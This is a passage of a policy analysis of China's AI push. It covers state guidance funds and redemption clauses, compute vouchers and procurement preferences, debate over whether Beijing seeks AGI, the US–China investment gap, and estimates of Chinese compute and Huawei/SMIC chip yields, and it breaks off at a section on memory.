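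AI became a national priority in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan's goal was for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) says the plan redirected existing state investment funds towards AI instead of creating new ones. Provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies to attract companies. Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11% in 2016. The plan can explain only part of that jump, because it came out halfway through the year.

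Officials at the time thought of AI mostly as facial recognition, speech recognition and factory automation. The current policy, the AI+ Initiative, dates from 2024. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan still described it as a "policy meme", a slogan that gave officials and companies a direction to pursue but no specific tasks.

The State Council published the details a month later in *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It wants AI agents and smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. In a short section on models, the State Council calls for new architectures and more efficient training, but it sets no target for how capable the models should be.

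Ministries and provinces then turn such goals into their own targets. In January 2026 the industry ministry published a plan for manufacturing that called for three to five general-purpose models in wide use, 1,000 industrial AI agents and 100 industrial datasets. Liaoning, an old industrial province, had already promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, moved AI much closer to the centre of economic policy. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso of Rhodium Group, 2026) counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the previous one and four in the one before that. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China newsletter, 2026) counts 30 in the new plan. The number depends on the method, but either count is a large increase. Local governments issued 584 policies with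 AI in the title in 2025, up from 235 in 2024 and two in 2016.

### How central money reaches a start-up

Government guidance funds are the main channel for state investment in young AI companies. They became more important as other investors left. Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture capital deals by value in 2018, but only about 20% in 2023. By 2024, state-owned capital supplied 82% of the new money going into Chinese venture funds, according to ChinaTalk.

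The central government rarely chooses the companies itself. The national venture capital fund that it launched in 2025 works like this:

1. The Ministry of Finance and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, set up the national fund.
2. The national fund puts money into three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta.
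3. The regional funds put money into smaller funds, which private venture capital firms usually run.
4. These firms pick the start-ups.

The government delegates because private investors know the industry better, and because it wants them and the regions to add their own money. It hopes every yuan in the national fund will eventually attract about ten yuan of investment.

Guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, which should suit companies that need a long time to become profitable. But local officials change posts every three to five years, and their promotion depends on what they can show before they move. Many therefore require companies that take their money to invest some of it locally, because a visible local project helps their record more than research that might succeed only after they have left.

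Private fund managers have their own reasons to hurry. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals include a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target such as listing on the stock market by a set date. If a fund invests ¥100 million at 8% simple interest and the company fails to list within five years, the company owes the fund ¥140 million, probably when it has little cash. The founder is also personally liable in about two-thirds of cases.

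Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court gives investors six months to use this right once the company misses its target. An investor who gives the company another year may lose the right, and other investors may claim the cash first. Funds have begun to pursue founders' personal assets and to put those who can't pay on a national blacklist of debtors. ChinaTalk estimates that this shortens the effective investment horizon to between three and five years.

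That is a bad way to finance a frontier lab, but the leading Chinese developers don't depend entirely on it. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba and ByteDance have large businesses of their own, and Zhipu and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong. The problem is probably worse for younger companies with unusual ideas.

The government knows that its investment is short-term. In the AI+ policy, the State Council calls for more "patient capital" and better ways to share risk, and Boullenois and colleagues report that Beijing is merging guidance funds and tightening central control over them. Tighter control may reduce copying between provinces, but it won't do much about the deadlines unless the government also changes how it promotes officials and how funds get their money back.

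### Cheap computing and early customers

Local governments also give start-ups computing vouchers to exchange for time in a data centre. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) puts their typical value at $140,000 to $200,000, though Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, has offered up to ¥8 million (about $1.1 million). These amounts are enough to adapt an existing model or run a small service, but nowhere near enough to train a frontier model.

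The vouchers help companies pay for computing power, while the national computing hubs are supposed to increase the supply. Under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, the state encourages companies to build data centres in western provinces, where energy is plentiful, to serve customers on the crowded east coast. The new Five-Year Plan calls for further work on a national network for sending computing jobs to data centres with spare capacity. It also raises the possibility of "ultra-large" computing clusters, which would be more useful for training frontier models.

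Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), sees the plan's focus on efficiency as a response to American export controls. She argues that the state can do little to speed up the engineering of better chips, but it can stop organisations from wasting the ones they have. Many state firms and agencies run their own small data centres, which use scarce AI chips less efficiently than a big cloud company would. The plan encourages these firms and agencies to move to providers such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud.

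State-owned companies are also important early customers. The agency that oversees the largest ones has told them to pursue "demand-driven" AI development. In the first half of 2024, government bodies and state firms invited bids for hundreds of projects involving large models, worth more than ¥1.3 billion (about $180 million) in total. That was more than twice the total for all of 2023, but tiny compared with China's rebates for electric car buyers.

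Since January 2026, procurement guidelines have formally favoured domestic products, including software. The Ministry of Finance has proposed taking 20% off the price of domestic products when officials compare bids. A Chinese bid of ¥120 million would count as ¥96 million and beat a foreign bid of ¥100 million. A Chinese supplier could charge up to 25% more than a foreign rival and still win on price.

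Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power bills cut by up to half. Charles Sun, another contributor to the forum, argues that the state doesn't need to tell companies which chips to use when it can make the ones it prefers the cheapest. Zhipu, for example, adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the Five-Year Plan was final, because public-sector customers had come to expect it.

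The state also uses "scenarios", real tasks for which a factory, hospital or city agrees to try a technology that has little market yet. The industry ministry introduced the idea around 2021, and its manufacturing plan calls for 500 AI scenarios, with uses such as quality control and predicting machine failures. Cities did much the same when they bought the first electric buses and taxis. The State Council wants national pilot bases where companies can test AI applications, and rules that tolerate failed trials.

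For some technologies, permission to operate matters more than money. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, gives the example of robotaxis. Chinese regulators let companies test them in designated zones while still working out the rules on liability and insurance. By March 2026 robotaxis had expanded to more than 20 Chinese cities, while six American cities allowed commercial services.

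Most of these policies create customers or lower costs, which is also how China supported electric cars. They help a company that already has a useful model much more than one trying to build the best model in the world.

### Does Beijing want the frontier?

If the Chinese government cares mainly about using AI, it might be content for its companies to stay a few months behind the US. Overtaking the US would then depend much more on the companies' own ambitions and money.

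In the RAND Corporation report *Full Stack*, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) found state support at every level of the industry, from chips to applications. They took the 2030 leadership goal seriously, but credited private companies with most of the progress and expected China to remain "at least a close second place". Kyle Chan (2026), the report's lead author, told a US congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers aren't trying to achieve AGI.

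*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) gives three reasons for this. Chinese officials are unsure that today's methods will lead to AGI soon. They don't assume that the first country to build it would gain a permanent advantage. And they think of AI as being like electricity or the internet, which no country "won". Some Chinese researchers are also confident that they can catch up later. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference in early 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical approach once it has been shown to work, and gave electric vehicles as an example.

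Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also see a strong focus by the Chinese state on spreading AI through the "real economy". They note that good open-weight models make this much cheaper, because each province can build its own applications without paying to train a frontier model.

But policy may reflect what China can do as well as what its leaders want. In the Brookings article on China's "multiple AI races", Chan attributes the emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to a shortage of chips and money. A government that badly wanted the best models but couldn't supply the chips to train them might adopt many of the same policies.

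Jamestown's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing wants both and sees no conflict between them. The 2017 plan included research on general AI. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore the "uncharted zones" of AI, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity". The city of Beijing and two ministries have backed an institute for general AI since 2020, and Shanghai launched an AGI research programme in 2025.

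Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI in the American sense, or just AI that isn't limited to one task. Chan prefers the second meaning and cites a 2023 article in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, that contrasts general AI with specialised AI. But the same article calls general AI "strong AI" and describes it as able to generalise the way people do, which is fairly close to what Americans mean by AGI.

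Jamestown errs in the other direction by using the term too broadly. It treats the AI+ targets for agents and smart devices as steps towards AGI, although companies already sell both. Two of its local examples are competitions for applications of general AI, which fit Chan's view equally well. The Beijing institute is better evidence for Jamestown's view, since it says it aims to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. However, the institute favours brain-inspired methods, and the leading Chinese models come from companies.

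The official statements from 2026 mostly support Chan. The Five-Year Plan mentions general AI only briefly, though according to *AI Safety in China* this is the first time the term has appeared in a major national document since 2023. Premier Li Qiang's annual work report, published at the same time, doesn't use the term. Li instead praised Chinese open-source models and called for faster adoption of AI agents. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference later in the year, Xi again emphasised open source and described AI as a public good, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

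The companies are much more ambitious. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has said he chose the name because reaching AGI was his "moonshot". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AI to go beyond AGI to a superintelligence that improves itself. The government hasn't discouraged such talk, and Li invited the founder of MiniMax, which also wants to build AGI, to a meeting in early 2026.

Public statements could hide a secret programme, so Chan suggests watching what Beijing does. A government racing to AGI would import as many advanced American chips as it could, take control of private data centres to pool their computing power, and stop companies from giving away their best models. He saw none of these signs in February 2026. The third has become less clear since then. Asia Society cites reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of advanced models, though the heads of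 Chinese labs said they had felt no pressure to keep their models closed.

Chan's signs would reveal a rush to the frontier more readily than a patient attempt to reach it. Limiting imports of Nvidia chips slows Chinese labs today, but it also gives Chinese chipmakers customers, which would make sense for a government that hoped to lead in ten years. The state is also making its most determined effort in chips. In the Five-Year Plan, it promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and a few other technologies, and Chan compares the drive for self-sufficiency to the Manhattan Project.

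Most likely, Chinese leaders would like to have the best models but don't think they need them soon. This could change quickly if they came to believe that being first would bring a lasting military or economic advantage.

### When the state gets in the way

The government has also held the industry back at times. Between 2020 and 2022, regulators blocked the financial company Ant Group at the last minute from going public, fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York. The crackdown mostly targeted consumer internet companies, so its effect on AI research is hard to measure. The crackdown, American restrictions and tighter Chinese financial rules all helped drive away investors. By 2024, venture capital fundraising in China was at its lowest level in almost a decade.

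Singer and Sheehan see a pattern in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. During the crackdown, Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and many officials believed that China had largely caught up in AI. ChatGPT's release showed them that it hadn't, and regulators became more flexible. A few policy swings aren't much evidence for a general rule, and a weak economy also encouraged the loosening. But if the pattern holds, Chinese labs could face tighter control just as they approach the frontier.

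After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, provincial officials reportedly began screening its potential investors and told headhunters not to recruit its staff, and some employees handed in their passports. Such measures help keep skilled people and secrets in China, but they make it harder for researchers to learn from colleagues abroad.

Content rules have been less of an obstacle than they first seemed. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed making developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which no developer of a large model could do. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version that July was softer. Developers still have to register their services and control what their models say about politics. But 238 generative AI services registered in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, so registration wasn't keeping many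 products off the market.

The pressure to use Chinese chips probably hurts the leading labs more. After the US relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing restricted imports of the chip to protect domestic chipmakers. Chan and colleagues describe a trade-off between faster progress on models now and better protection against sanctions later. Restricting imports mainly hurts the companies trying to reach the frontier, because they need the most computing power.

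In August 2025 an NDRC official promised to prevent "disorderly competition" in AI, the kind of duplication and price-cutting that had hurt carmakers and solar companies. The Reuters commentary *China backseat driving risks sending AI off course* warned that the state has a poor record of picking winners in fast-changing technologies. Several chip companies it backed later collapsed. DeepSeek, by contrast, was a little-known company that few officials would have chosen to back.

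The campaign has been fairly mild so far. The NDRC has made it harder to get approval for new data centres and has told local governments not to copy each other, but ChinaTalk found few meaningful results. A stricter campaign might leave more chips for the largest developers by stopping cities from scattering scarce supplies across small data centres, but that would make it harder for another DeepSeek to emerge.

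## How much money would it take?

To match American investment in AI, China would have to spend roughly $660 billion a year more than its companies spend now. China could afford part of that, but its biggest companies run short of chips before money, while its independent developers say they already can't afford to train the largest models.

### What each country spends

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, from September 2026, has the best like-for-like comparison. It forecasts that Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. It puts American data centre investment at around $800 billion, nearly six times the Chinese figure.

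| Measure | US | China | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI infrastructure, 2026 | About $800 billion | $139 billion | Data centres and the chips in them |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion | No direct equivalent | Everything they build or buy, for AI or not |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Private investors' money, not state funds |
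| Developers' revenue, mid-2026 | $105 billion | $10.7 billion | Recent revenue at an annual rate, for OpenAI and Anthropic and for seven Chinese developers |
| Government funds' investment in AI, 2000–2023 | No comparable figure | $184 billion | A 24-year total |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. If investors put $10 billion into OpenAI and OpenAI pays it to Microsoft for computing power, Microsoft may use the money to build a data centre. The same $10 billion then appears under both private investment and capital spending.

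The figure for the four American companies comes from their own forecasts, which Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up in October. The total includes spending on things like Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Higher spending also doesn't always mean more computing power. ByteDance raised its 2026 budget by at least 25% as memory prices rose, according to Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*.

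The private investment figures, which put the American total at 23 times the Chinese one, come from Stanford's AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global and by Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*. They are already out of date. Ifeng 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports that Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. Some of this came from stock market listings, which private investment figures usually leave out. In October DeepSeek was raising at least another $12 billion, about as much as Stanford's figure for all of China in 2025, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.

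The revenue gap between US and Chinese AI developers is about ten to one. Anthropic earns $65 billion a year and OpenAI $40 billion, while ByteDance, the largest Chinese developer by this measure, earns about $4 billion. The comparison leaves out Google and the money Tencent makes by using AI to sell more advertising.

### What the state has put in

ChinaTalk reports that Chinese government guidance funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) of committed capital at the end of 2024, more than the US will invest in AI data centres this year. But that total covers 2,178 funds for all kinds of industries, built up over two decades, and it falls to 6.44 trillion yuan without infrastructure partnerships. It also counts what investors have promised to the funds, which can be much more than they have paid in or the funds have spent.

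Adding up the funds can also count the same money more than once. A yuan that passes through all three levels of the national venture capital fund adds three yuan to the total capital of Chinese funds, but the start-up at the end receives only one.

The national funds most relevant to AI are much smaller:

| Fund | Launched | Size (billion yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip fund, first round | 2014 | 138.7 |
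| Chip fund, second round | 2019 | 204 |
| Chip fund, third round | 2024 | 344 |
| AI industry fund | January 2025 | 60 |
| Venture capital fund, for AI and other technologies | 2025 | 100 |

The three rounds of the chip fund add up to 687 billion yuan, more than 11 times the size of the AI fund. Huxiu 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026), a summary of Rhodium's findings, reports that government funds and investment platforms have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023, and that banks, most of them state-owned, supplied another 14%. Private capital, by contrast, paid for most of the investment in models and applications. One reason for the difference is that a company can borrow against its servers but not against its researchers, who are a model developer's main asset.

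The $184 billion that Stanford attributes to government funds averages less than $8 billion a year over 24 years. The current rate is probably a little higher. State funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. If that share applies to the 282 billion yuan of equity investment made by late August, the state invested about 70 billion yuan, or $10 billion. This estimate excludes cheap loans, land and electricity, as well as spending by state-owned telecoms companies.

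### The comparison with electric cars

Kennedy estimates that state support for electric vehicles totaled $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023, or about $15 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will spend about $15 billion every eight days in 2026. Their third-quarter spending of $210 billion came close to the 15-year total for electric vehicles.

Another $15 billion a year would raise Chinese investment in AI infrastructure by only 11%, so a programme the size of the one for electric cars couldn't close the gap by itself. But the Chinese government wouldn't necessarily have to find $660 billion a year, for several reasons.

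Most importantly, the electric car figure counts only state support, while the AI figures count all investment. Car buyers and private investors paid for most of the electric car industry's growth. If the state covered 11.4% of an AI programme of $800 billion a year, matching its support for electric cars as a share of sales in 2023, it would pay $91 billion a year. At 40%, roughly the share in the early years, it would pay $320 billion. These are only rough guides, because sales differ from investment, but even the lower figure is six times the average annual state support for electric cars.

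Support also grew over time, which the average doesn't show. Kennedy's figures imply about $28 billion a year from 2018 to 2023. Boullenois and colleagues cite an estimate of 342 billion yuan (nearly $50 billion) for car subsidies in 2025 alone, including payments to people who traded in old cars. China can evidently spend far more than $15 billion a year on an industry it prioritizes.

Lower costs in China help only a little. Estimates of how far the yuan is undervalued range from 16% to 25%, which is a crude guide to how much further money goes in China. But about 65% of Google's infrastructure spending goes on servers and networking equipment, which Chinese companies can't buy much more cheaply than American companies can. If China's spending is split the same way, adjusting only the other 35% by the higher estimate would raise its $139 billion to about $155 billion.

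Data centres are also cheaper to run in China because industrial electricity there costs 30% to 60% less than in developed markets, according to Bank of America research cited by Huxiu.

Finally, much of the American investment goes to serving customers, including customers of ordinary cloud computing. A country that only wanted to train the best model could spend less, but it would also have fewer paying customers to help fund the next one.

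### Can China pay?

The Chinese government has less money to spare than it did when it built up the electric car industry. Government revenue fell to 15.4% of GDP in 2025, compared with an average of about 34% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The IMF puts the deficit at 14.3% of GDP on a broad measure. Bank assets grew 18% a year from 2007 to 2016 but only about 9% from 2017 to 2024, and credit growth slowed again in 2025. Wright (2026) argues in *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* that policymakers aren't dealing with the underlying problems.

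Older industrial policies also use a lot of the money. Subsidies for making electric cars and batteries totaled $17.5 billion in 2024, when both industries already had too many factories. Carmakers, airlines, steelmakers and oil companies were among the largest recipients of direct grants that year. Banks have had to lend more to struggling state-owned companies, many of them in industries with overcapacity.

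Government spending on science and technology grew by about 5% a year in 2024 and 2025, while total government spending grew by only about 1%. The 2026 budget raises science and technology spending by another 7.1%, to nearly 1.3 trillion yuan. The central bank has also raised its quota of cheap funding for banks that lend to technology companies, from 200 billion yuan in 2022 to 1.2 trillion in early 2026. All of this money is spread across every field of technology, so only part of it goes to AI.

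China could still pay for much more AI if its leaders made it a high enough priority. Even in 2027, according to Huxiu, AI will account for only 1.5% to 2% of the country's total investment. Rhodium Group expects AI infrastructure spending of about $193 billion that year, so reaching $800 billion would mean roughly quadrupling it. By Huxiu's measure, AI would then account for 6% to 8% of total investment.

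Industrial policy costs China about 4% of GDP a year, by the IMF paper's estimate. That is more than $700 billion, so the state already supports its favoured industries on this scale. But some of that support is cheap land and uncollected tax, which officials can't simply turn into data centres. They would also have to take support away from companies and provinces that depend on it. Boullenois and colleagues think Beijing can keep funding industrial policy generously for at least five years, but expect it to spread the money across more and more industries.

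### Is money what holds China back?

Tencent is the best evidence that money hasn't been the main problem. Its capital spending fell in 2025 because it couldn't get enough AI chips. Once supplies improved, spending rose to 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to Eastmoney 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports that large advance payments inflated that figure, but a company short of money couldn't have made them.

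New American restrictions then cut the supply again, so Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance can't be sure of getting what they want to buy, even though they have the money. In November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions were an obstacle for every Chinese company and that Tencent's next model might take longer, as Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026) reports. The three companies are now moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

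The large companies also seem to have had some room to spend more. The investment bank Jefferies calculates that Chinese cloud companies' capital spending was 25% of their total sales in the second quarter, compared with 33% for American ones. Borrowing is also cheap. Tencent paid about 2.8% on its long-term yuan loans in 2025, while the big American cloud companies pay an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds.

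Logan Wright, a co-author of the Rhodium report, thinks chips get too much attention. He told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models." He was raising money this year, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but his company's revenue is only about $500 million a year.

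Even the large companies are starting to spend more cash than they bring in. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which is the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter was higher than its operating profit. The businesses that fund this investment, such as advertising and online shopping, depend on Chinese consumers, whose spending is slowing.

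American developers have an advantage that state funding can't easily replace. Customers pay them well for better models, and the revenue helps buy the computing power for the next ones. Most leading Chinese models cost between $0.04 and $0.50 for a standard task, while the best Claude models cost $2 to $4. The Doubao chatbot has more than 200 million daily users but brings in less than 1 million yuan ($150,000) a day, mostly from shopping commissions. Sales can grow quickly, as Zhipu's did when its annual revenue rate rose from $74 million to $1.6 billion between January and August. But Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

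ChinaTalk argues that Chinese AI companies mainly need customers abroad, rather than more funding. This is closer to Wright's view than it sounds, because foreign customers would bring in the revenue that Chinese developers lack.

The large companies are probably limited more by chips than by money now, while the independent developers are limited more by money. But if chips became plentiful, the large companies would soon run short of money too. Three of them already have negative cash flow, even though China's total investment is only about a sixth of the American level. The large companies could borrow more, since they hardly use the bond market, and ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks in September. Reaching the American level of investment would still take far more revenue or much more state support. Rhodium expects any extra state money to go mainly to chips,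 not to frontier developers.

### Could American spending falter?

American companies also have less cash left after their spending and are borrowing more. The free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They borrowed $163 billion in those six months, up from $90 billion in all of 2025.

Investors have become less eager to lend to the large technology companies. In February they offered almost $5 for every dollar of bonds the companies sold, but by July they offered less than $2. OpenAI and Anthropic also each get 80% of their business revenue from the top 1% of their business customers, who have the most to gain from switching to cheaper models, including Chinese ones.

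Spending looks unlikely to stop suddenly in the next year, though. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google has $924 billion of future purchase commitments. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a trillion dollars between them next year.

A loss of investor confidence would have to cut American spending by about three-quarters to bring it down to the level Rhodium expects for China in 2027. Such a loss of confidence might also hurt Chinese developers, which depend heavily on the stock market. Investors value Moonshot at about 50 times its annual revenue and DeepSeek at 163, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. China's STAR 50 index of technology companies had already fallen by 43% between late July and late November.

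## Can China get enough computing power?

China probably can't match American computing power before 2030. Chinese companies have access to about 14% of the world's AI computing power, and in 2026 Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. China has plenty of electricity, but it can't make enough advanced chips or enough of the memory they need.

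### Who has how much

Researchers usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the calculating speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Where the compute came from | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
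| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |

In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for the work it does, and also got 2.8 million. The two authors didn't compare numbers until they had finished. Both methods involve a lot of guessing, though, so the close match may be luck. Smuggled chips are especially hard to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts them at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

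China's share of the world's AI compute is smaller without rented and smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is located in the US and about 10% in China.

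Chinese experts give higher figures. *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Engineering who puts China's share of global capacity at 21% and the US share at 46%. He was describing computing capacity in general, which may include ordinary servers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading American developers were using in December 2025:

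| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about as much as all Chinese companies combined. OpenAI's compute had also quadrupled in a year.

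A single training run needs far less than this. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. At 30% of its chips' top speed, it could complete a very large training run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. As RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues, China can concentrate enough compute on a few important projects to train competitive models. The shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many customers they can serve.

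China's computing power is growing quickly, but so is the world's. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) reports that the country had 2,592 EFLOPS (quintillion calculations a second) of AI computing capacity at the end of September, up 146%, or about 2.5-fold, in a year. That is equal to about 2.6 million H100s if officials count 16-bit calculations, or half as many if they count simpler 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that global capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so China was roughly keeping its share.

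A Chinese government researcher expects the country to have nearly 10,000 EFLOPS of computing power by 2030. That would equal at most about 10 million Nvidia H100 chips, less than half the computing power Nvidia will sell in 2026 alone. Official forecasts may turn out too low, but if this one is right, China is not about to catch up with the US in computing power.

### From a design to a working chip

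Designing AI accelerators is no longer China's weakest point. Huawei has supplied roughly three-quarters of the compute from Chinese chipmakers, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others also sell accelerators. But Huawei's chips are still much slower than Nvidia's. Epoch AI finds that the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 and, for 4-bit calculations, about a seventh as fast as the B300.

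Huawei's chip compares better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950DT at roughly $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, but the two chips can move about the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Memory speed often matters more when a model is generating an answer, which is one reason Chinese companies have found it easier to use domestic chips for inference than for training.

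According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. Huawei also admitted that it couldn't meet demand. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Huawei compensates partly by connecting more chips. Its new system links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with every other at full speed, while traffic between distant chips in Huawei's system has to share links that may be congested. Huawei's system works well only if software keeps most communication between neighbouring chips.

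#### Making the silicon

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's new chips and must do so without EUV lithography. Its older machines use light with a much longer wavelength, so SMIC prints the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and creates another chance for error.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more than its current best. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that engineers who took apart a Huawei phone chip made on SMIC's best process found denser circuits than before, but still a large gap in energy efficiency.

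Chip manufacturing capacity is also short. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and the company raised its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In July, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's chip designers than their ability to design chips.

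Yield makes the shortage worse. A chipmaker prints many copies of a design on a round silicon wafer and cuts them into pieces called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random across the wafer, it is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² phone chip work, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. With the same number of defects, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work.

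The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each, so at that defect rate:

1. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 of these dies.
2. The formula gives a yield of 35%, so about 50 dies work.
3. Two dies go into each chip, which makes 25 chips.
4. If packaging ruins one chip in five, 20 are left.
5. Each has half the speed of an H100, so the wafer produces about 10 H100-equivalents. For 4-bit calculations, that is about three B300s.

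The real number could be higher, because designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and use the rest. But the example helps show why Huawei made its dies smaller. Its previous chip had two dies of about 665 mm², and the same wafer would produce only about four H100-equivalents if used for that chip. A better factory would also help a lot. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite yields below 50% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC. If 90% of the Ascend 950 dies worked, a wafer would produce about 26 H100-equivalents.

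Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At 10 H100-equivalents per wafer, Huawei would need about 2.3 million wafers a year to match that.

#### Finding the memory

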